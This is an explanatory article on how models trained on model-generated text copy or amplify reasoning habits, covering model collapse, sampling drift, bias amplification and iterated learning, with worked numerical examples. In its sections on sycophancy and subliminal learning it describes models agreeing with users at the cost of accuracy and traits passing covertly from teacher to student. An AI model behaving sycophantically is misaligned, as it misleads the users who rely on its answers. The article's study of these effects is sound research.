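# Which reasoning habits get amplified when models train on model-generated text

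## What would count as a reasoning habit being amplified?

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a large amount of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text. Developers now also train models on text that other models wrote, or that the same model wrote earlier, including worked solutions to mathematics problems, sample conversations, and judgements about which of two answers is better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of such synthetic data as a once-niche technique that is now a core part of aligning models and teaching them to reason.

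Model-generated text conveys habits of reasoning as well as facts, such as how sure the writer sounds, how quickly it concedes to an objection, and whether it rechecks its work. A model that trains on the text can learn these habits along with the content, and may show them less than the model that wrote the text, about as much, or more. Researchers can test which of these happens if they first decide exactly what to compare.

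### How model-written text enters training

In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the simplest possible version. The model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trains on all the solutions without any check for correctness. It wrote better code afterwards. The name "self-distillation" is a little confusing because distillation ordinarily involves two models. A teacher, usually the larger and more capable one, answers a set of prompts, and a student trains on the answers.

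*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a distilled student sometimes outperforms a model trained on the original data, because the teacher's predictions smooth out noise, but that it can also inherit the teacher's persistent errors, even when data is abundant. A student can also pick up a trait that isn't visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises this effect, known as subliminal learning, in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats writes only continuations of number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats.

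To train a model on preference pairs, a developer supplies two answers to each prompt, labels one as chosen and the other as rejected, and adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Models can write both answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 125,000 such pairs in the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, wrote every rejected one. A model trained on these pairs can learn any difference between the two models' answers, including differences the developer didn't intend to teach.

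In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward often comes from outside the model, such as from a program that checks the final number in a mathematics problem, but some methods take it from the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model produces several solutions to a problem, and those that reach the most common final answer get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the model's own confidence as the only reward, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also lists methods in which models judge their own responses. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) observes that if most of the samples agree on a wrong answer, rewarding the most common answer reinforces the error.

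The web is the only route by which model-generated text can enter training data without a developer choosing to include it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained text written or edited by AI, up from near zero before 2022. They estimate that the share has recently grown by about eight percentage points a year, and that it is lower on the best-connected sites (11.6 per cent) than on the least connected (27.5 per cent). These are shares of pages; the share of model-written words in a finished training set could be higher or lower, depending on how the developer filters the crawl.

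A single model can be trained through several of these routes in turn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that adds step-by-step reasoning traces in the later part of base training and more synthetic examples in the next stage, then uses preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. A habit in the finished model could have entered at any of these stages.

### Habits of reasoning

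A reasoning habit, or epistemic disposition, is a stable tendency in how a model forms, holds or revises its answers. A tendency is stable if it appears across many questions and wordings. Habits are also distinct from knowledge. Two models may have learned the same capitals and dates, but one of them may still abandon a correct answer as soon as a user expresses doubt.

Overconfidence is placing more confidence in answers than their accuracy warrants. Sycophancy is agreement at the expense of accuracy, and it takes at least two forms. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish deference to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B") from capitulation, in which the model abandons an answer it has already given because the user objects. They argue that the two have different origins in training, so a study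 that measures one has not measured the other.

Self-confirmation occurs when a model treats its own earlier or most frequent answer as evidence that the answer is right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes this as a choice-supportive bias, in which models grow more confident in an answer because they have given it and keep it despite contrary evidence. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses "confirmation bias" for a problem in training, where a network overfits to its own wrong pseudo-labels, which are answers it produced that training then treats as correct. A model could show the first bias in conversation without training having entrenched its mistakes, or the reverse.

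The same model can show both self-confirmation and sycophancy, as the title of the 2025 paper suggests, even though the first is too much firmness and the second too little. It may give too much weight to its own first answer until someone objects, and then too much weight to the objection.

### Copying and amplification

Suppose a teacher model wrongly agrees with the user on 20 of 100 test questions. A student model trains on the teacher's output and then answers the same questions. The student has copied the habit if it wrongly agrees on about 20 questions, and amplified it if it wrongly agrees on 30.

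Both models need to be tested on the same questions because total failures alone don't show how easily chance could produce the difference between them. For example, the teacher might fail on 20 questions and the student on 30. If the student fails on all of the teacher's 20 and ten more, all ten differences point the same way, which coin-tossing would produce about once in 500 trials. If the student instead gets 15 of the teacher's 20 right and fails on 25 others, the differences split 25 to 15, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 times in 100.

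The choice of baseline matters as much. Earlier work on classifiers usually compared a model with its training data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) defines amplification as a model making certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training-data statistics would suggest. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) describes dataset biases that are "not only replicated, but exacerbated". When a model wrote the data, it is more informative to compare the student with that model, because a developer may have discarded part of what it wrote. The student's own rate before training is also useful. If a student's rate of agreement falls from 35 to 30, it still agrees more than its teacher, but training has made it less agreeable.

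For self-training, the baseline is simple because the model that produced the text is also the earlier version of the student. Preference pairs have two producers, and the fair comparison is with the one that wrote the chosen answers. If a student shows a habit twice as often after training but still less often than that model, it has not amplified the habit. Web text has thousands of unknown producers, so it is hard to establish that training on it amplified a habit.

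### Confidence that rises while accuracy stands still

Measuring overconfidence takes more than a count, because a model's confidence can be wrong in more than one way. Researchers measure confidence by the probability a model gives its chosen answer, how often repeated samples agree, or a number the model states. The invented example below shows one model's results on five questions before training and two possible sets of results afterwards.

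| Question | Answer | Confidence before | After: surer | After: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 2 | right | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 25% | 56% | 25% |
| Average confidence | | 60% | 84% | 60% |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. To calculate expected calibration error, a common measure of the mismatch, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With all five answers in one bin, the error is zero before training and 24 percentage points for the more confident model.

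The surer model ranks its answers in the same order as before, but its confidence temperature, meaning how confident it is overall, has changed. Models compute the probability of each possible answer i from its raw score zᵢ by the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ), where τ is the temperature. Raising τ flattens the probabilities and lowering it sharpens them, so a developer who notices that a model has become too sure can choose a larger τ, typically by fitting it on questions with known answers.

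Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example contains six pairs of right and wrong answers. Before training, the right answer has higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. In the reordered model, the right answer has higher confidence in three, which is no better than guessing, although the model's average confidence still equals its accuracy.

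*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats AUROC as unaffected by a change of temperature. This is strictly true when every question has two options, but with more options, a change of temperature can change which answers rank as more confident. For example, halving the temperature raises an answer at 50 per cent, with alternatives at 48, 1 and 1, only to 52 per cent, but it raises an answer at 45 per cent, with alternatives at 19, 18 and 18, to 67 per cent. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, accordingly recompute AUROC after rescaling, and claim only that rescaling cannot in general repair poor discrimination.

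Accuracy is 60 per cent in all three columns, but the change in confidence matters to somebody who acts on any answer above 85 per cent confidence. Before training, that rule selects one answer, which is right. With the more confident model, it selects three, one of them wrong. Sumit and colleagues make the same point about self-training, where a model can become worse by growing more certain of its mistakes, even though its accuracy stays the same. They also warn against using raw calibration error to compare remedies. Their starting model was right 57 per cent of the time at an average confidence of 96 per cent, and almost anything that makes such a model less confident lowers the error. They therefore calibrate the model first and measure how far it moves from there.

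### Four possible causes

If a student's rate of wrongly agreeing rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the cause could simply be chance. A student learns from a finite batch of text. If the teacher wrongly agrees in 20 per cent of cases overall, a batch of 100 answers will contain between 16 and 24 such cases only about three times in four, and a student that reproduced its batch perfectly would match the batch's rate rather than the teacher's. These sampling errors favour no direction, so they should roughly cancel if researchers repeat the experiment with fresh samples. They still do damage when training continues over many rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists sampling error among the sources of model collapse, the gradual loss of rare content when models keep training on generated data.

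A second possibility is that the student already leaned that way before training, which is called having a prior. A student that wrongly agreed on 40 questions before training, and then learned from a teacher that did so on 20, may well end up at 30. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) treats self-training as a form of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced and a shared prior can build up from one learner to the next. To detect the effect of a prior, researchers can train students with different starting points on the same data.

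Selection changes the training data before the student sees it. Suppose the teacher wrongly agrees in 20 of its 100 answers, and a filter discards half of the other 80, perhaps because the judge scores friendly answers higher. Wrong agreement then appears in 20 of the remaining 60 answers, or 33 per cent, so a student that merely copies the data will exceed its teacher's rate by 13 points. Voting, grading and keeping only the confident answers are all selection in this sense. Guo and colleagues compare a filter that keeps the best-scoring 70 per cent of passages with a control that keeps a random 70 per cent, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of having less text.

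Another factor is the training procedure, which includes how the developer draws answers from a model, how often training repeats each answer, and what the training objective rewards. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example in which a set of photographs shows healthcare workers who could equally be nurses or doctors, and two-thirds of the labels read "nurse". A system that labels new photographs by sampling from its learned probabilities calls two-thirds of them nurses, while one that always outputs the likeliest label calls them all nurses. Both systems have the same data and learned probabilities, but the second passes on a far more lopsided set of labels to whatever trains on them next.

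They also prove a limit on how much such a loop can amplify bias. If each retraining adds at most δ to the bias in its data, and each round adds m new examples from people and k from the model, the total amplification never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of each, and 10δ with nine model-written examples for every human one. With no new human examples, the formula gives no limit.

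The causes can also work in opposite directions in a single run. Suppose a filter raises the rate of wrong agreement in the data from 20 to 33 per cent, but a student with little tendency to agree ends up at 30 per cent. Comparing only the teacher's 20 per cent with the student's 30 would hide the fact that the student's rate was lower than the rate in its training data.

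## What is lost when models train on their own output for many rounds?

A single round of training on generated text usually changes a model only slightly, but the changes can build up when each model's output trains the next. The best-known result is model collapse, the loss of rare content and eventually of quality. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to a wide audience with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* that July. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model begins to lose rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

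### How rare content disappears

Collapse begins when a model generates a finite batch of text. Something the model produces once in 10,000 passages will probably be missing from a batch of 1,000. A new model trained only on that batch has no example of it and learns to give it little or no probability, so the next batch is even less likely to contain it. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the main cause of collapse. The error would vanish if the batches were infinitely large.

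They also describe two secondary errors that would remain even with unlimited data. The first arises when a model is too simple to represent its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts much of its probability in the valley between them. On its own, this error would do damage only in the first generation, because a bell curve can represent another bell curve's output perfectly. The second error comes from the learning procedure, such as the choice of training objective. The errors can offset each other, but more often they compound.

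In the simplest mathematical case, the learner reproduces the frequencies in its batch exactly, so the only error comes from sampling. An item whose frequency drops to zero can never return, and after enough rounds only one item is left. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve, whose spread shrinks to zero with certainty when each generation refits it to a fixed number of samples from the last one.

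Both results describe what happens eventually, which can take many rounds. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally calculate in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the number of rounds before a chain forgets a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original text. The bell curve's spread disappears after about as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

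Shumailov and colleagues tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Over the generations, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. The damaged models had still learned something, since OPT-125m had scored 115 before any training on the articles. But given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each round, perplexity rose only slightly.

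This decline probably came mainly from how the researchers generated text, rather than from chance. They used beam search, which keeps the few most probable continuations at each step and discards the rest. This removed unusual wording that random sampling would sometimes have kept.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In that experiment, generated text replaced most or all of the original data. On the web, new text mostly joins the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training chains of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection as large as the original. When each new collection replaced the last, the models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories. When the researchers added each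 collection to everything that came before, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so even the original data came from models.)

Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, which alone could explain the difference. The researchers therefore ran a chain in which the dataset grew just as fast but consisted entirely of new model-written text each round. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the original stories themselves must have helped.

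They explain the result with a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to data that the previous one generated. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulates, round i adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. In the growing but fully synthetic chain, round i adds error proportional to 1/i, and the total grows without limit, although very slowly. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, similarly conclude from a statistical model of language that collapse is unavoidable on synthetic data alone, and that mixtures can avoid it if the synthetic part is small enough.

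Whether accumulation prevents collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), they argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a chain as collapsing only if its error keeps getting notably worse. In another of their experiments, they trained models on accumulated data to generate pictures of faces. The later pictures still varied in major respects such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, a loss that Shumailov and colleagues would call early collapse.

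For a study of reasoning habits, the loss of rare content matters more than average error. A model that seldom rechecks its work could stop doing so entirely with hardly any effect on how well it predicts text on average.

### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose a model rechecks its work in 2 per cent of its answers. It writes 100 answers, and a new model learns to recheck exactly as often as those answers do. There is a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 contains a recheck, in which case the new model has no example to learn from and the habit is lost. In the other 87 per cent of cases the habit survives at an average rate of 2.3 per cent, so the average over all cases is still 2 per cent (0.87 × 2.3).

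If each new model writes 100 answers for the next, the habit disappears from slightly more than half of all chains after five rounds, and from about 70 per cent after ten. The average across all chains remains 2 per cent because the habit becomes more common in some of the chains where it survives. Eventually, every chain reaches either 0 or 100 per cent and stays there. Since the average is still 2 per cent, the habit must have taken over in 2 per cent of chains. Under pure drift, then, a habit's probability of taking over equals its starting share.

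Chance removes rare habits, but it does not by itself explain why one kind of habit would consistently replace others. If overconfidence started in 2 per cent of answers and became universal in chain after chain, something other than chance would have to be favouring it. A single chain is much weaker evidence, especially if the habit was common at the start. An overconfident style that starts in 60 per cent of answers will become universal in 60 per cent of chains by chance alone.

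In a batch of 1,000 answers instead of 100, the probability of missing a habit that appears in 2 per cent of answers falls to about two in a billion per round. Developers usually train on far more examples than that, so drift is mainly a risk for habits that are extremely rare, or that appear only in a narrow kind of problem with few examples.

The same mathematics of drift applies to genes and words. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, proposes drift as a null model for language change, which researchers should try to reject before claiming that speakers favoured one form over another. His main example is New Zealand English, which formed in the nineteenth century as immigrants from different parts of Britain and Ireland mixed. For each of several sounds, one pronunciation became standard, and two of these had started as minority forms. Drift could explain that pattern, but the speed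 was much harder to explain, because the dialect formed in about 50 years among some 100,000 speakers, and drift in so large a population should have taken far longer. A habit that spreads through a chain of models much faster than drift would allow for the batch size would give similar grounds for rejecting chance.

Drift also requires each form to be copied in proportion to how common it is. Blythe notes that the dynamics become fundamentally different when this condition fails. The settings used to generate text can easily cause that. If a model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and the only alternative 40 per cent, sampling at half the normal temperature squares the odds, and the first answer appears 69 per cent of the time. A new model that learns this share exactly and samples in the same way will produce that answer 84 per cent of the time, and the next model will produce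 it 96 per cent of the time. The more common answer always displaces the other, however large the batches are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their replacement chains deteriorated faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

### Larger models and mixed data

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those now in use. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained further on them. It wrote either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

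The models got slightly worse. The smaller one's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompts, and the larger one's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both also got worse at predicting the original training text. A control run with the same training settings on a billion tokens of human-collected text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3. This suggests that the generated text, rather than the extra training, caused the decline.

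The researchers then tried selecting better text. They had the smaller model write three billion tokens and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. None of the three selections raised the average above its starting point. They also found no consistent link between how varied a batch was and how well the next model performed. GPT-4o, used as a judge, increasingly preferred the original text to the generated text as the rounds went on.

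Nakamura and colleagues conclude that unaided self-training tends towards collapse, and that the reported successes probably owe more to the knowledge people add through prompts and filters. Their experiments don't test the second claim. Zhang and colleagues' code-writing model improved after training on its own unchecked solutions, with people supplying little more than the problems and the sampling settings, which suggests that slight help can be enough. Readers can also learn little from benchmark averages about reasoning habits such as overconfidence.

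Real training sets usually mix old and new text by people and models. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse repeated training in which every round adds new human and model-written examples, the two kinds can't be told apart, and nothing is discarded. Let α be the human share of each round's new data. Suppose that, on purely human data, the learner's error falls at least as fast as n⁻ᵖ as the number of examples n grows. They prove that, with mixed data, the error falls at least as fast as t to the power −min(p, α) as the number of rounds t grows, apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal.

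The chain therefore approaches the truth even if most of the new data is synthetic, though perhaps extremely slowly. With p = 0.5, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds if the human share is 60 per cent, and 1,024 times as many if it is 10 per cent.

If the human data has a constant bias, the chain converges to that bias. For example, if people sound too sure in 30 per cent of passages, the chain settles at 30 per cent, so it copies the bias rather than amplifying it. This agrees with the limit on amplification that Taori and Hashimoto proved for feedback loops, which is zero when retraining itself adds no bias. But Wang, Niu and Li's result assumes that the learner would match any data given enough of it, and that each generation samples faithfully from the last. A learner with a persistent bias of its own breaks the first assumption, and a procedure that favours the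 likeliest output breaks the second.

### Bias that grows without collapse

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles drawn equally from outlets rated left, centre and right. The model then wrote continuations of the articles, which became the training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of each generated article.

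Before this training, 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles leaned right and 47.9 per cent were centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 per cent, and training on generated articles raised it to a peak of 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation. The centre's share stayed at about 35 per cent, so the right's gain came almost entirely from the left's share.

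The experiment generated text by always picking the model's most likely continuation, with no random sampling, so ordinary sampling drift can't explain the shift. But this method can exaggerate a leaning by itself, as the nurse example in the previous section showed, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the model's starting bias. The later measurements are also less trustworthy, because the classifier was trained on ordinary news, and by the tenth generation one article was largely "the president" repeated.

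To separate bias amplification from collapse, the researchers tried to prevent collapse and checked whether the bias still grew. In their first tests, the bias did not grow. Keeping 10 per cent of the real articles in each round preserved the quality of the text, and the right-leaning share in the tenth generation was only 41.9 per cent. Accumulating all earlier data gave 42.7 per cent. When they started a new chain from centre-leaning articles alone, keeping 10 per cent of those articles again prevented collapse, but the centre-leaning share rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent.

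The second chain shows that text can stay readable while its slant grows. It is weaker evidence of amplification than it first appears, because every human article in the training data was centre-leaning. Later generations produced a larger share of centre-leaning articles than earlier ones, but that share was moving towards the 100 per cent in the human data. Wang, Niu and Li's theory also predicts movement in that direction when the human data is biased.

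Wang, Wu and colleagues give a more general argument for treating the two processes as distinct. Training changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error on the data. If the same step also moves them in the direction of an existing bias, the bias grows. A step of size η changes the bias by −η(u · ∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the training error and u is the direction of greater bias, so the bias grows whenever u · ∇L is negative. Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, but bias can grow this way even with unlimited data.

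They illustrate the argument with a simulation that uses 100,000 samples per round, enough to make sampling error negligible. When each round gave extra weight to whatever the previous model considered likely, the distribution moved towards the first model's bias and became more and more peaked. Without the weighting, it stayed stable for ten rounds. The simulation shows that amplification can happen without drift from sampling error. But the weighting is an assumption about how earlier training influences later training, and real models may not behave that way.

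The researchers also examined 66 trained versions of GPT-2 to see whether the same neurons were linked to changes in political bias and text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that correlated with changes in political bias, 1,033 had weights that correlated with changes in text quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance. The overlap is close to that number, which is consistent with separate mechanisms, although correlations can't show that either group of neurons causes the changes.

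Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ask the same question about gender. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, split evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round by either completing the first 30 tokens of a real one ("seeded") or imitating three examples ("few-shot"). Some chains kept training the same model, while others started afresh each round and passed on only the text. To measure bias, the researchers had each model choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for a real biography. They compared its success rates for men and women and combined the differences into a gap score. Before any training on generated text, the gap score was 13.2 and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.1 per cent.

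| Chain | Gender gap after rounds 1 to 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, seeded | 15.8, 15.4, 15.9, 20.4, 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Same model, few-shot | 16.4, 18.8, 15.6, 13.9, 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Fresh start, seeded | 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3, 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Fresh start, few-shot | 16.4, 16.4, 18.2, 19.7, 18.9 | 37.3% |

All twenty gaps are larger than the starting value. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap rose by about three points or more in every chain while MMLU fell by less than two. The later rounds of the same-model chains are harder to interpret. In the seeded chain, the gap jumped to 20.4 only after MMLU had fallen by almost seven points. In the few-shot chain, the gap shrank again as MMLU fell to the level of random guessing among four options, perhaps because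 a model that is nearly guessing treats men and women more alike.

They also cite improving perplexity as a sign that the models had not degraded. But they measured it on each round's training text, so lower perplexity may only mean that the text had become more predictable. In the GPT-2 chains, perplexity fell even as the articles became incoherent.

The fresh-start chains give cleaner evidence, because the gap widened with much less damage to general ability. But the gap still moved by as much as four points between rounds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The first round of training on human biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2, so generated text isn't the only possible source of the increase. The direction of change in individual professions is more informative, because drift would have been as likely to weaken existing stereotypes as to strengthen them.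 In the seeded same-model chain they strengthened, and the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

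## Why would repeated learning strengthen a bias the learner began with?

In the drift calculations above, each new model copied the rates in its batch exactly and had no bias of its own. The theory of iterated learning describes chains of learners that do have one. Cognitive scientists developed it to explain why human languages share features such as regular grammar. Its central result, from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007), is that if all the learners in a chain share a bias, the chain tends to move towards that bias, whatever the first learner was taught. How far it moves depends on how the learners turn evidence into a decision.

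### A chain of Bayesian learners

Griffiths and Kalish give each learner a set of hypotheses about what produced its data. The prior, P(h), is the probability that the learner assigns to hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, the learner updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The updated probability, P(h | d), is the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior therefore includes anything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to learn, such as limited memory and earlier experience in other areas. A language model's prior includes the effects of its architecture and all its previous training.

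The first learner in the chain sees some data, chooses a hypothesis and produces new data from it. The second learner starts from the same prior, sees only the first learner's data, and produces data for the third in the same way. Learners can choose a hypothesis in two ways. A sampler chooses each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior, so it chooses one with a posterior of 70 per cent seven times in ten. A maximiser always chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior.

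For samplers, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis as the chain gets longer. Suppose that at some point learners hold each hypothesis with its prior probability, P(h). Their data then follows the distribution P(d), and the next learner holds h with probability Σ P(h | d) P(d), summed over all possible data, which equals P(h) again. Because each learner depends only on the one before, the learners form a Markov chain, which approaches this same distribution from any starting point, provided it can pass from any hypothesis to any other. The original data loses its influence because it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

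The amount of data passed between samplers changes only how quickly they converge. The result also holds for learners that average their predictions over all hypotheses instead of choosing one, and for large populations in which everyone learns from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) confirmed the prediction with people who learned relationships between two quantities from one another's answers.

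Sampling therefore strengthens a habit only if the habit starts out rarer than it is under the prior. A habit that starts out more common than that becomes rarer, and one that starts at the prior's level stays there on average. Amplifying a habit beyond that level requires a learner that does something other than sample.

### Two answering styles

Suppose there are two styles of answering, assertive and hedged, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner sees one example from the previous learner, and the example matches the previous learner's style with probability q. An example is weak evidence of that style when q is 0.55 and much stronger evidence when q is 0.8.

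| | q = 0.55 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for assertive after an assertive example | 65% | 86% |
| Posterior for assertive after a hedged example | 55% | 27% |
| Assertive learners in the long run: samplers | 60% | 60% |
| Assertive learners in the long run: maximisers | 100% | 50% |

Samplers end with a 60 per cent probability of being assertive in both cases. With q at 0.8 and a hedged first learner, the probability that the next three learners are assertive is 39, 53 and 57 per cent. If the first learner is assertive, it is 74, 65 and 62 per cent. With q at 0.55, the probability is almost 60 per cent after one generation. The only exception is q = 1, where every example reveals the style perfectly, so all later learners keep the first learner's style.

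Maximisers behave differently because they adopt the most probable hypothesis, however small its lead. When q is 0.55, a hedged example lowers the posterior for the assertive style only from 60 to 55 per cent. Assertive still ranks first, so every learner adopts it whatever the example looked like, and a modest initial leaning becomes universal. When q is 0.8, a hedged example lowers the posterior to 27 per cent, and the learner adopts the hedged style. Every learner then follows its example. Examples of either style are misleading one time in five, so the chain spends half its time in each style.

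The outcome changes at q = 0.6, where a hedged example exactly cancels the prior. Above that value, maximisers end at 50 per cent, which is less assertive than the prior. They would also end there with a prior of 0.51 or 0.79, as long as one example could outweigh it. Maximising can therefore exaggerate a bias or erase it, depending on how strong the evidence is.

More examples also strengthen the evidence. When q is 0.55, two hedged examples do not quite outweigh the prior but three do, so maximisers that see three examples each end at about 90 per cent assertive instead of 100. Learners can also fall between the two types. Those that sample from their posterior at half the normal temperature end at 69 per cent assertive when q is 0.55.

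Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in a larger simulation of how grammar might emerge. Their learners chose among 260 miniature languages for naming four meanings. Four of these languages were compositional, meaning that each part of a word stood for part of the meaning, and together they had half of the prior probability. Samplers used the compositional languages about half the time. Maximisers used only compositional languages unless each learner saw at least three examples.

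The strength of a habit at the end of a chain can therefore be a poor guide to the strength of the original bias. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that, in grammar, a weak preference in individual learners may be enough to produce a nearly universal feature of human languages. Similarly, a model that became assertive in every answer after many rounds may have started with only a slight tendency to be assertive.

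The prior has the most influence where data is scarce. When Guo and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on generated text for ten generations, English verbs shifted from irregular to regular forms. The rare "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the common "went" still appeared in 94 per cent of the places that required it in the tenth. Drift alone would not consistently favour regular endings. A habit such as admitting ignorance might be lost in the same way if it appears in few training examples.

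More data can protect what the first learner knew. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) imagine an English speaker who learns Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages, and teaches it to another English speaker, who teaches the next. If the lessons have a fixed length, the chain eventually reverts to English. They prove that Quenya can survive indefinitely, with a probability as close to one as desired, if each generation's lessons are slightly longer than the last. The length only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the generation number.

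### Amplification in language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models that learn from one another's output. They divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a new model starts from the shared prior and learns from its predecessor's examples. In the interaction phase, it uses what it has learned to perform a task, and feedback rules out hypotheses that don't work. In the transmission phase, it picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and writes examples for the next model.

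Their Proposition 1 states that after enough generations, all the probability settles on one hypothesis. That hypothesis is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak, among the hypotheses that the interaction phase allows. A slight preference in the prior thus becomes certainty. This helps if the favoured hypothesis is correct, since a model that is right 55 per cent of the time could become right almost always. But if two hypotheses are good, the chain loses the one with the slightly lower prior.

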